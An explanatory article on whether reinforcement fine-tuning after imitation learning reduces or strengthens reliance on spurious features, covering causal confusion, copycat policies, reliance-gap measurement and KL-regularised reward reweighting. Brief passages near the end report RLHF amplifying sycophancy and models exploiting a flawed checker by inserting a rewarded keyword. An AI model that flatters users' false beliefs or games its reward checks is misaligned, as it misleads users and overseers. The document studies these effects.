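# Does reinforcement fine-tuning after imitation reduce or increase reliance on spurious features?

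## Imitation, reinforcement and how reliance on a spurious feature is measured

Many AI systems learn what to do in two stages. Both stages train a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the system observes to what it does or writes. In the first stage, imitation learning, engineers train the policy to reproduce actions demonstrated by a person or another system. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict the demonstrated action directly from the observation. Imitation learning is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when it starts from an already trained model, such as a language model that receives further training on example answers. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the policy makes its own attempts, a reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. RL that starts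 from a policy already trained by imitation is called reinforcement fine-tuning.

Language models for mathematics often follow this order. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), for example, describes RL that starts from an SFT model and reuses part of the SFT questions. Driving systems also follow it. *RAF-VLA* (2026), which trains a model to plan a path from driving input, treats RL after SFT as the standard strategy for recent models of its kind. *FocusDrive* (2026) motivates the RL stage by noting that a road scene can have several good plans, and that matching the one annotated plan does not fully capture how good a plan is.

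Demonstrations show what the demonstrator did but not why, so a model that imitates them can learn to rely on the wrong feature. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two identical networks that learn to drive by behavioural cloning. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the car brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both networks fit the demonstrations well, but the one that sees the dashboard learns to brake only when the light is on. If a stop lasts fifty video frames, the light is on in 49 of them, so the rule "brake if the light is on" matches the driver's behaviour in almost every frame. On the road, a car following this rule never starts to brake, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

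Suppose the engineers then let that car practise in a simulator, with a penalty for collisions. Practice might break the habit, leave it unchanged, or make the policy rely on a new shortcut. To find out which, we need to know what each stage optimises and how to tell whether a policy depends on the light.

### The two objectives

Write $x$ for an observation, $a$ for an action and $\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$ gives to that action. Behavioural cloning on a set $D$ of demonstrated pairs minimises the cross-entropy

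$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\right].$$

If the driver braked and the policy gave braking a probability of 0.9, the loss on that frame is 0.11; at a probability of 0.1 it is 2.30. For a language model, $x$ is the prompt plus the text so far and $a$ is the next token, a word or piece of a word. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, squared error can replace cross-entropy. The loss depends only on agreement with the demonstrator in situations the demonstrator met, and it has no term for collisions.

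Reinforcement learning maximises something else:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

Here $y$ is a whole attempt, such as a drive or a written answer, and $r$ is its reward. The attempts are on-policy data, meaning that the policy in training generates them. The second term is the KL penalty, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the policy and a reference policy give to the policy's own outputs. The reference is usually the frozen imitation policy, so the penalty is zero at the start of RL and grows as the outputs drift away. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and some experiments drop the term. The penalty discourages departures from incidental habits as much as from useful ones.

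The reward is a design choice. *RAF-VLA* and *FocusDrive* both use a driving score that covers collision avoidance, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards the policy for staying close to a recorded expert's path, so the policy learns from its own attempts but is still trained to imitate the expert. Switching to RL therefore doesn't necessarily add new information about what good driving is.

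Two algorithms for raising $J$ recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), alternates between collecting a batch of attempts and taking several gradient steps on it. For each action it estimates an advantage, roughly how much better the outcome was than a learned value function predicted, then raises the action's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if negative. A clipping rule removes any gain from moving the ratio of new to old probability outside a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2, which discourages steps large enough to damage the policy.

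*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but drops its value function. The policy answers each prompt many times (64 in that paper), and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers earn the same reward, the prompt supplies no reward signal. This is one reason practitioners often sample far more answers per prompt than they would with PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

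### Spurious features, distribution shift and misgeneralized goals

A spurious feature, such as the brake light, accompanies the right action in training but does not make it right, so the link can fail elsewhere. Calling a feature spurious involves a judgement, as Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks should not matter, and whether a film's genre should matter when predicting its rating depends on the application. They trace such links to either a common cause or selection, where how the data were collected creates an association that does not exist in the wider world. For the brake light, de Haan and colleagues' analysis points to a common cause, the state and action one moment earlier. If the driver was already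 braking for a pedestrian, the light is on now and the pedestrian is probably still in the road, so the driver keeps braking.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in testing or use. Imitation produces it even when the world stays the same, because the policy trains on situations that result from the expert's actions but, once it drives, faces situations that result from its own. A small error leads to a position that the expert never occupied, where the old association between light and braking no longer prevents further errors.

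Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy, after a shift, competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal test for it in RL agents. The agent must earn low reward in the new setting, and its behaviour there must be more probable under a mixture of goal-pursuing agents than under a mixture of policies without goals. They say it requires training varied enough to build robust skills and a proxy that tracks the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea to any learning method, including imitation, and adds the requirement that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

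The brake-light car probably does not qualify, because it just fails to stop. A better case would be a car that had learned to follow the vehicle in front and did so smoothly and safely, but to the wrong destination.

### Reliance, accuracy and forgetting

A policy relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes the policy's behaviour. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the success rate on test cases that differ from the training cases in a stated way. Forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill during later training. A decline in OOD accuracy does not prove reliance, though people often treat it as proof, because forgetting or an unfamiliar format could also cause it.

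*DeepSeekMath* reports a case of forgetting. A small language model trained on 400 billion tokens of computer code solved 25.0% of the problems in one programming test, HumanEval, and 40.0% in another, MBPP. After a further 150 billion tokens of mathematics, it solved only 12.2% and 17.0%, because it had stopped training on code. Training on code and mathematics together instead gave scores of 29.3% and 39.4%. All of this was broad training on text, with no reinforcement and no misleading cue.

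Reliance can change while accuracy stays the same. Consider an invented example with 1,000 frames from the human driver's recordings, none of them in the training set. The driver is braking in 500 frames. The light is on in 490 of those, and the other ten are the first frames of a stop. Policy A brakes exactly when the light is on. Policy B decides from the road, ignores the light, and makes ten mistakes. It fails to brake in five frames where the driver is braking, all with the light on, and brakes in five where the driver is not. We then make two copies of every frame, identical except that the light is on in one and off in the other.

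| | Policy A (follows the light) | Policy B (follows the road) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the recorded frames | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Brakes, light edited to on | 100% | 50% |
| Brakes, light edited to off | 0% | 50% |
| Reliance gap | 100 points | 0 points |

If RL turned B into A, or A into B, accuracy on the recordings would not move.

In this example, the edited frames would lower A's accuracy, since half its decisions on them are wrong, but a model can rely on a spurious feature without becoming less accurate. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on mathematics problems. Its rate of pointless web searches was 22.6% with an irrelevant tag in the prompt and 2.7% without it, but its accuracy was almost the same, at 53.4% and 54.0%. Because a model can run a search, ignore the results and still answer correctly, scoring only the answers would have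 missed this model's reliance on the tag.

### Three ways to measure

The most direct measurement is the reliance gap. For some behaviour $b$, such as braking or searching, it is

$$\Delta = \Pr(b \mid x \text{ with the cue}) - \Pr(b \mid x \text{ without the cue}),$$

averaged over many observations $x$, with everything else in each pair identical. The pairing matters because of the difference between conditioning and intervening, which Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain with a garden sprinkler: selecting the days on which it happened to run also selects a season, whereas turning it on oneself does not. The same trap awaits anyone who merely sorts the driver's frames by the state of the light. Policy B brakes in 99% of the frames where the light happened to be on and in 3% of those where it happened to be off. That makes a difference of 96 points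 for a policy that ignores the light completely. Pedestrians, of course, account for all of it.

Paired inputs have weaknesses too. A tester has to suspect a cue before toggling it, and the edit must change nothing else. Changing only the cue is easy for a light or a tag but hard for the sentiment of a document, as Veitch and colleagues note. An average can also hide effects that cancel, for example if the light makes a policy brake more in town and less on the motorway. Finally, a gap between paired inputs after training is hard to interpret without the gap before training, which may not be zero. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model's rate of Python calls on one set of factual questions already differed by 3.1 points before any RL, depending on whether a notebook-style header stood above the question.

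A related design tests which of two features a classifier relies on. The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* trained classifiers to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested them on English code and Spanish prose. The fine-tuned classifier had learned to sort by language rather than by the presence of code. Across 1,326 such feature pairs, a single strength score per feature predicted which one the classifier would rely on for 92.4% of left-out pairs under fine-tuning. The feature a model relies on is therefore partly predictable, at least for a small model classifying text. The post leaves policies and RL to future work, and its author thinks at least one of its conclusions is more likely than not to be wrong.

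Measuring worst-group accuracy requires labelled cases rather than edited ones. The tester sorts cases into groups by correct answer and spurious attribute, computes accuracy in each group, and reports the lowest figure. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, calls it the most common metric for robustness to spurious correlations. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied it to Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. An ordinary classifier scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Stopping training early lowered the average only to 93.8%, but lowered the worst-group score to 6.7%.

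This measure works well in the braking example, where policy A gets none of the ten unlit braking frames right, so its worst-group accuracy is zero, compared with about 99% for B. But the recordings contain no frames in which the light is on and the driver isn't braking, so accuracy for that group can't be measured. A group can also have low accuracy because its cases are hard, even if the model doesn't rely on the cue. Since the metric counts only right and wrong answers, it would also miss most of the pointless searches. Nor do rankings on one benchmark reliably hold on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. There is evidence from language models that differences between groups can shrink while overall accuracy hardly changes. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*,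 Sun and Troitskii (2026) deleted part of the change that fine-tuning had made to a model's weights, which cut the gap by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

OOD accuracy is the easiest of these measures to collect but the hardest to interpret. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game in which jack, queen and king all count as ten, then tested them with the same cards worth 11, 12 and 13. In a separate test, they changed the suits from black to red. A lower score under the new rule shows that something failed to carry over, but it doesn't identify what.

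A high out-of-distribution score can also mislead if the shift leaves the spurious correlation intact. For example, frames recorded in another city would show different buildings, but the brake light would be as informative as before. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular out-of-distribution benchmarks leave such correlations intact, and that this helps explain why models with better in-distribution accuracy regularly do better on them. Averaging over a benchmark can hide exceptions to this pattern. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found coherent subsets of widely used benchmarks where it does not hold. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data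 together with nuisance features can reverse the pattern, so that models with better in-distribution accuracy do worse out of distribution.

### The question in testable form

The reliance gap is therefore the better measure when researchers can edit the input, and it should be reported alongside the accuracies. To test the effect of RL, researchers can train a policy by imitation, freeze a copy, and measure its gap on a fixed set of pairs, $\Delta_{\text{before}}$. They then apply RL to the policy and measure $\Delta_{\text{after}}$ on the same pairs. If the size of the gap has fallen towards zero, RL reduced reliance; if it has grown, RL increased it. The results should also include scores on earlier skills, because a policy that can no longer brake will also show no gap.

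What an experiment can show depends on which training stage introduces the cue. Yang and colleagues compared the same language model before and after GRPO, with the KL penalty off, and planted their cue in the RL data. Their design can therefore show RL creating reliance on a cue, but not removing reliance learned through imitation. Testing for removal requires putting the cue in the demonstrations and then deciding whether it stays informative during RL, becomes random or disappears.

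The experiment also needs a comparison run, because any further training might shift the gap. A second copy of the frozen policy should receive a similar amount of extra imitation training on the same situations. Otherwise, an effect of more training or of different data could be mistaken for an effect of reinforcement.

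## Why imitation copies incidental correlates, and when practice corrects them

Giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse, as including the dashboard did in the brake-light example. De Haan and colleagues call this failure causal misidentification. The cloned policy relies on a correlate of the expert's actions instead of their cause. Held-out demonstrations don't expose the error, because they contain the same correlations.

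To test whether extra information does this kind of harm more widely, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input of policies for five standard tasks: MountainCar (driving an underpowered car up a hill), Hopper (controlling a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They added it as an extra number in the first two tasks and as a symbol drawn on the screen in the games. Control policies had the same architecture and demonstrations, but received random noise instead of the number and saw the game screens without the symbol. Every policy reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the controls' reward, or never matched it. In Pong, they predicted held-out demonstrations better than the controls did but played worse.

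The same paper reprints driving results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks on overhead images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a record of the car's recent path.

| | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
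| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision figures vary a lot (6.49 ± 5.72 with the past path), and the comparison doesn't show which part of the history the policy relied on. The benchmark tests are better evidence because their two versions differ only in the planted action.

### Intervening to find the cause

De Haan and colleagues' remedy starts by training one network to act under any mask, where a mask hides some of the input features. Hopper's state has 14 numbers, which allows 16,384 masks. Recorded demonstrations can't identify the mask that keeps the causes and hides the correlates, so the researchers try two ways of intervening.

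One way to find the correct mask is to run the policy. The policy acts under a sampled mask for a whole episode, and a linear model estimates from the total reward how much each visible feature helps. Later episodes favour masks that these estimates rate highly. On MountainCar and Hopper, this found the correct set of causes within tens of episodes. The other way is to ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policy's actions differ most between masks, then keep the mask that best predicts the answers. This also worked on MountainCar and Hopper, but not on the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of reward.

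Both methods need causes and correlates to be in separate features. When the experimenters rotated MountainCar's state so that each feature mixed the two, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

The policy-execution result is directly relevant to reinforcement fine-tuning because the method removes the correlate using only episode reward. But its problem is easier, because training under random masks has already produced a policy that ignores the previous action, and reward is needed only to select it. Reinforcement fine-tuning usually starts from a single policy that relies on the correlate, and has to find the alternative through chance variation in that policy's attempts.

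### Copying the last action

Two consecutive video frames usually reveal the previous action, even when it hasn't been deliberately added to the input. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues that this accounts for many reported cases of causal misidentification. Its example is a car that waits at a red light and sets off when the light turns green.

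Suppose a driving log has 100 frames and the driver changes action four times. The action stays the same in 95 of the 99 transitions between frames, so a policy that repeats the previous action is right 96% of the time. A policy that bases its actions on the road but makes six scattered mistakes is right 94% of the time. Choosing by accuracy on the log would therefore favor the policy that repeats, even though it is wrong all four times the driver changes action. When that policy drives by itself, it repeats its first action forever, so a car that starts out parked never moves.

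Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. It should arise when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can recover past actions from its input. They looked for it by training a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. If the imitator copies, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were in all six simulated robot tasks. On Hopper, the squared prediction error was 0.00107 for the imitator and 0.00860 for the expert. Imitators that were more predictable relative to the expert tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. On Half-Cheetah, a task with a two-legged running robot, some imitators never started to move.

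Earlier frames can also help a policy. These policies saw joint positions but not velocities, which they could only infer from earlier frames. In five of the six tasks, the policy that saw two frames got more reward than the policy that saw one. On Half-Cheetah, the reward rose from −38 to 820, compared with 1,336 for the expert. The earlier frame reveals both the velocity and the last action, so removing it to hide the last action would also hide the velocity.

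### Whose actions are in the history?

A copycat policy goes wrong because it responds to its own past actions as if an expert had chosen them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. It predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half, because it treats its random choice as evidence about the boxes, as the expert's choice was.

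Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, extend the argument to long sequences of actions. Each episode has a hidden context $c$, such as a target speed, which the expert sees and the learner doesn't. They draw three causal diagrams:

- **The expert's recordings.** Arrows run from the context to the states and also to the expert's actions, so the actions are evidence about the context.
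- **The learner in action.** The context still influences the states, but the learner chooses its actions from the history alone. Only the consequences of those actions carry information about the context.
- **What off-policy imitation assumes.** Off-policy imitation, such as behavioural cloning, trains on the expert's recordings alone. Its implicit picture is that the expert took every action up to now and is just handing over control. The arrow from the context to the past actions is still there, although the learner took those actions itself.

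Bayes' rule turns the difference into one factor. Let $h_t$ be the history up to time $t$, $\pi^E$ the expert's policy and $T$ the probability of the next state. The two methods then imply different beliefs about the context:

$$p_{\text{off}}(c\mid h_t)\propto p(c)\prod_{i=1}^{t-1}\pi^E(a_i\mid c,s_i)\,T(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,c)$$

$$p_{\text{on}}(c\mid h_t)\propto p(c)\prod_{i=1}^{t-1}T(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,c)$$

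Swamy and colleagues test this on a five-armed slot machine, a problem they take from Ortega and colleagues. One arm is correct in each episode, the expert usually pulls it, and every pull gives noisy feedback about whether the chosen arm was correct.

In an illustrative example of how the latch forms, the expert pulls the correct arm 90% of the time and each other arm 2.5% of the time, and the feedback is wrong 30% of the time. The learner pulls arm 1 at random and gets negative feedback. This multiplies the odds of arm 1 against any other arm by 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, so the on-policy belief in arm 1 falls from 20% to about 10%. The off-policy calculation also multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.025, or 36, because it treats the pull as the expert's, and an expert rarely pulls a wrong arm. Belief in arm 1 therefore rises to 79% despite the negative feedback. The learner pulls arm 1 again, and the next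 negative feedback usually strengthens the belief further.

If the feedback were wrong only 1% of the time, the combined factor would be 0.36 and the learner would switch to another arm. A less reliable expert also helps, because an expert who is wrong half the time lowers the factor of 36 to 4. Swamy and colleagues found sharp boundaries of this kind. Where the off-policy learner failed, it was still pulling its first arm after 2,000 steps, so it was right in about one episode in five. The on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

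They also tested two simulated running robots that had to reach a target speed known only to the expert. Adding five steps of history lowered the average reward of behavioural cloning but caused no sharp decline under DAgger, an on-policy method in which the learner acts, the expert says what to do in the situations the learner reached, and the answers are added to the training data. Each result is based on four runs.

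The theorem behind these results requires the context to stay fixed during an episode and the history to eventually reveal it. The learner's policy class must include a policy whose mismatch with the expert shrinks to zero as the history grows, and the learner must be able to recover from early mistakes with a limited loss of reward. Under these conditions, on-policy imitation can match the expert's average reward over very long episodes. The bound for behavioural cloning instead adds up its errors over the whole episode, and for some problems the loss is that large. Because the guarantee for on-policy imitation concerns average reward over an endless episode, it gives little assurance about early failures, such as a car crashing before the learner has worked out the context.

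This theorem is about imitation, so it supports reward-based RL only by analogy. It covers on-policy methods that need no task reward. DAgger relies on the expert's answers, and the others, such as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), train the policy until its attempts resemble the expert's. RL also trains the policy on histories that contain its own mistakes, which is what breaks the latch, but it has no label giving the right action in each history. A car that never leaves the kerb may earn the same reward on every attempt, which leaves GRPO with no reward signal.

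### Confounding, or unfamiliar situations?

A serious objection to the causal explanation is that the learner in de Haan and colleagues' experiments can see the relevant variables, so strictly speaking nothing confounds the data. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the main problem is distribution shift made worse by feedback. Cloning would recover the expert's policy given unlimited demonstrations of every situation and a flexible enough network. Without these, the learner relies on features that predict well in the demonstrations, and its first mistake takes it into a situation they don't cover.

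If the chance of an error at each step is $\epsilon$ and an episode has $T$ steps, the expected number of errors can grow as $T^2\epsilon$ under cloning, but only as $T\epsilon$ under DAgger. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the worst case is 10 errors under cloning and 0.1 under DAgger. Spencer and colleagues also show that recordings and a simulator are enough, without an interactive expert, if the demonstrator occasionally visits every state the learner will reach. They accept that cloning would fail even with infinite data if a cause were truly hidden. Swamy and colleagues analyse that case.

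The dispute affects which remedy to choose. More varied demonstrations should fix a shortage of coverage, but they won't reveal a context that the learner can't see. More data can also fail to help when nothing is hidden. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a small network to correct a frozen robot policy, using the difference between the human operator's action and the robot's as the target. If the small network receives the robot's action as an input, it can copy that action with the sign flipped. This cancels the robot's policy, and the small network must then learn the whole task from a handful of corrections. They prove that the problem is then equivalent to plain cloning on any dataset, and they solve it by withholding that input.

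### Do spurious correlations explain failures with long histories?

Robots often need memory, for example to know which drawers they have already searched. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked in *BPP* why policies that receive long histories do badly. In simulation, policies given the plain history did better than earlier work had suggested, partly because they predicted 50 actions at a time. When they predicted only 10, performance fell sharply. That fits the copycat account, since repeating the last action predicts the next 50 poorly.

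In their most telling experiment, they tried to help a robot policy enter a seven-digit password by training its image encoder to predict how many buttons it had already pressed, which is what it needs to remember. The encoder's accuracy improved on new expert recordings, but on the policy's own attempts it fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 56% to 19%. An encoder can learn to predict a useful quantity from incidental cues if the recordings show only smooth, expert-like progress.

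Experiments on real robots compared policies that saw the current frame, a plain history, or a few keyframes that a vision-language model had picked out as important events. The keyframe method is called Big Picture Policies (BPP).

| Success rate | Current frame | Plain history | Keyframes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11.1% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Scoop marshmallows twice | 40.0% | 25.0% | 65.0% |
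| Replace a mug | 0.0% | 5.0% | 60.0% |
| Rebuild a stacked puzzle | 6.5% | 21.0% | 56.0% |

Some policies with plain history continued the dropping motion even when the gripper was empty. Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute this to poor coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length and demonstrations contain few of them. On the mug task, policies with plain history performed as well as those with keyframes once there were enough demonstrations. This favours Spencer and colleagues' account over one based on a hidden cause.

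Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, are more doubtful that long histories are the problem. They trained nearly 200 policies and found that plain history often works, given enough data and a suitable architecture. With 100 demonstrations and a 92-frame history, they achieved a high success rate on a version of the marshmallow task, though on a different robot. Architecture may explain part of the disagreement, because the diffusion transformer they tested did badly with long histories, and Sobol Mark and colleagues also used one.

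In another of their tasks, a robot pushed a block to the centre of a table and then back to the side it came from. Long-history policies trained on only 24 demonstrations often failed to push the block properly, but those that managed it usually chose the correct side. Agarwal and colleagues infer that the policies lacked manipulation skill rather than memory. That doesn't rule out a spurious correlation, because a policy that replays recorded motions would also push badly. In a further task, longer histories lowered both the validation loss and the success rate, as in Pong, but each setting had only one training run.

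Together, the two studies make it likely that policies with long histories learn patterns that fail when the policies act on their own. How much of the failure this explains seems to depend heavily on the data and the architecture. Neither study measured a reliance gap, because neither changed one feature of the history while holding the rest fixed.

### Remedies without practice

Several remedies use only the recordings. Wen and colleagues train a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and train the policy to make that recovery harder. The second network also receives the current action as input, so the policy loses only the information about the past that it doesn't need for choosing the current action. On Hopper, this raised the reward from 293 to 1,086, close to the 1,120 that DAgger reached after 1,000 queries. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker,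 the method reached 1,296, well short of DAgger's 2,170.

*GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to guide the policy's attention, and *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) learns a causal graph inside the policy. These methods rely on outside knowledge or assumptions about what matters. For instance, Wen and colleagues' method requires someone to have already identified the previous action as the spurious feature. Swamy and colleagues doubt that any purely offline method can provide a strong guarantee.

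### What practice should change

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes what an agent can learn by seeing from what it can learn by doing. A policy that imitates demonstrations learns only by seeing, while one that practises also learns by doing, but only about things its actions affect. For example, a car's actions change its speed, its brake light and its record of past actions, but not the colour of the buildings.

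*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives a clear example of a correlate in the scene. In its bookshelf experiment, a robot had to pull out a book horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, white backgrounds appeared more often with horizontal pulls. Against a white background, the cloned policy succeeded 44% of the time, and it often pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised success to 84%. Practice could have had a similar effect if it included stacked books in front of white backgrounds, but if white backgrounds appeared only with unstacked books, following the colour would not reduce reward.

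Noise in the environment can also create correlations. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates contexts that the expert can see from disturbances that nobody sees, such as wind that affects both the states and the recorded actions. In the paper's simulated ticket-pricing task, cloning, with or without history, did little better than a random policy. The paper's method did much better, but it assumes that the disturbance acts additively and that its influence ends after a known number of steps.

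Whether reinforcement fine-tuning should reduce reliance on a correlate therefore depends on where the correlate comes from. If the demonstrator's own behaviour created it, as with the brake light or the last action, practice should shrink the reliance gap, provided the policy sometimes departs from its habit and the reward changes when it does. The correction may still be partial. A car could learn to start braking for pedestrians but keep braking for as long as the light is on, because a reward that counts only collisions would not penalise this. If the correlate is built into the environment, the gap should shrink only if practice includes situations where the correlate no longer predicts the right action.

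## What a reward can and cannot remove

How much reinforcement fine-tuning changes a habit depends on how common the habit is after imitation, how much more or less reward it gets than the alternatives, and how strongly the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the imitation-trained one. A short derivation gives the exact relation for an idealised learner.

### How a reward reweights outputs

Take a single prompt $x$. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that imitation produced, which also serves as the reference in the KL penalty, and suppose that training can set the probability of every output $y$ freely. The policy with the highest penalised reward is then

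$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right].$$

RL multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the results sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this by rewriting the penalised reward of an arbitrary policy $\pi$:

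$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every policy. The KL divergence from $\pi^*$ is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Physicists know $\pi^*$ as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

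Now let $g(y)$ be 1 if an output shows some feature, such as a pointless web search, and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the change in the feature's rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\left(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z(x)}.$$

This follows directly from the formula for $\pi^*$. The new rate is the old policy's average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$ divided by its average of $e^{r/\beta}$, and subtracting the old rate leaves a covariance. A feature therefore becomes more common exactly when it goes with higher exponentially weighted reward among the old policy's own outputs. Shapira and colleagues use the rule to explain why training on human preferences can make a model more likely to endorse a user's false beliefs. (They write $\beta$ for what is $1/\beta$ here.)

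Suppose that 30% of outputs show the feature, $\beta$ is 0.25, and the reward depends only on whether the feature is present. The odds of the feature start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and RL multiplies them by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is the reward with the feature minus the reward without it.

| Reward difference $d$ | Factor on the odds | Rate before RL | Rate after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 7.39 | 30% | about 76% |
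| 0 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| −0.5 | 0.14 | 30% | about 5% |

In this idealised setting, reinforcement fine-tuning can strengthen, keep or reduce a spurious habit, depending on the sign of $d$. The size of the change depends on $d/\beta$, so at *DeepSeekMath*'s $\beta$ of 0.04, a reward difference of 0.08 would have the same effect as a difference of 0.5 does here. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses the share of wrong answers during training with an imperfect checker. Without a KL penalty, that share ends at zero or one, but with any penalty it settles at a single value in between.

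When rewards vary within each group, average reward may not predict whether the feature becomes more or less common. Suppose outputs with the feature earn 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, while all other outputs earn 0.2. Outputs with the feature have the lower average, and at $\beta=1$ their share falls from 30% to 29%. At $\beta=0.25$ it rises from 30% to 55%, because the exponential weighting gives much more weight to the few outputs that earn 1. Shapira and colleagues point out that rare, very high rewards can reverse the direction of change.

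### Habits that make no difference to the reward

A useless but harmless habit can survive, as the middle row of the table shows. For example, searches that leave accuracy unchanged do not affect a reward for correct answers. The covariance is then zero, so the optimal policy keeps them at their old rate. Engineers can remove such a habit by penalizing it. A penalty of 0.05 per search would lower a 30% rate to 26% at $\beta=0.25$ and to 11% at $\beta=0.04$.

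In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models to add and subtract decimal numbers with a flawed checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen keyword. They then replaced it with a correct checker on some training steps. Where the flawed checker had only held back progress, using the correct one on one step in ten restored most of that progress. In most cases the models kept using the keyword, because they learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The habit was not purely neutral, since the flawed checker still rewarded the keyword on the other steps. But the result shows that regular correct rewards do not necessarily remove a habit that is compatible with correct answers.

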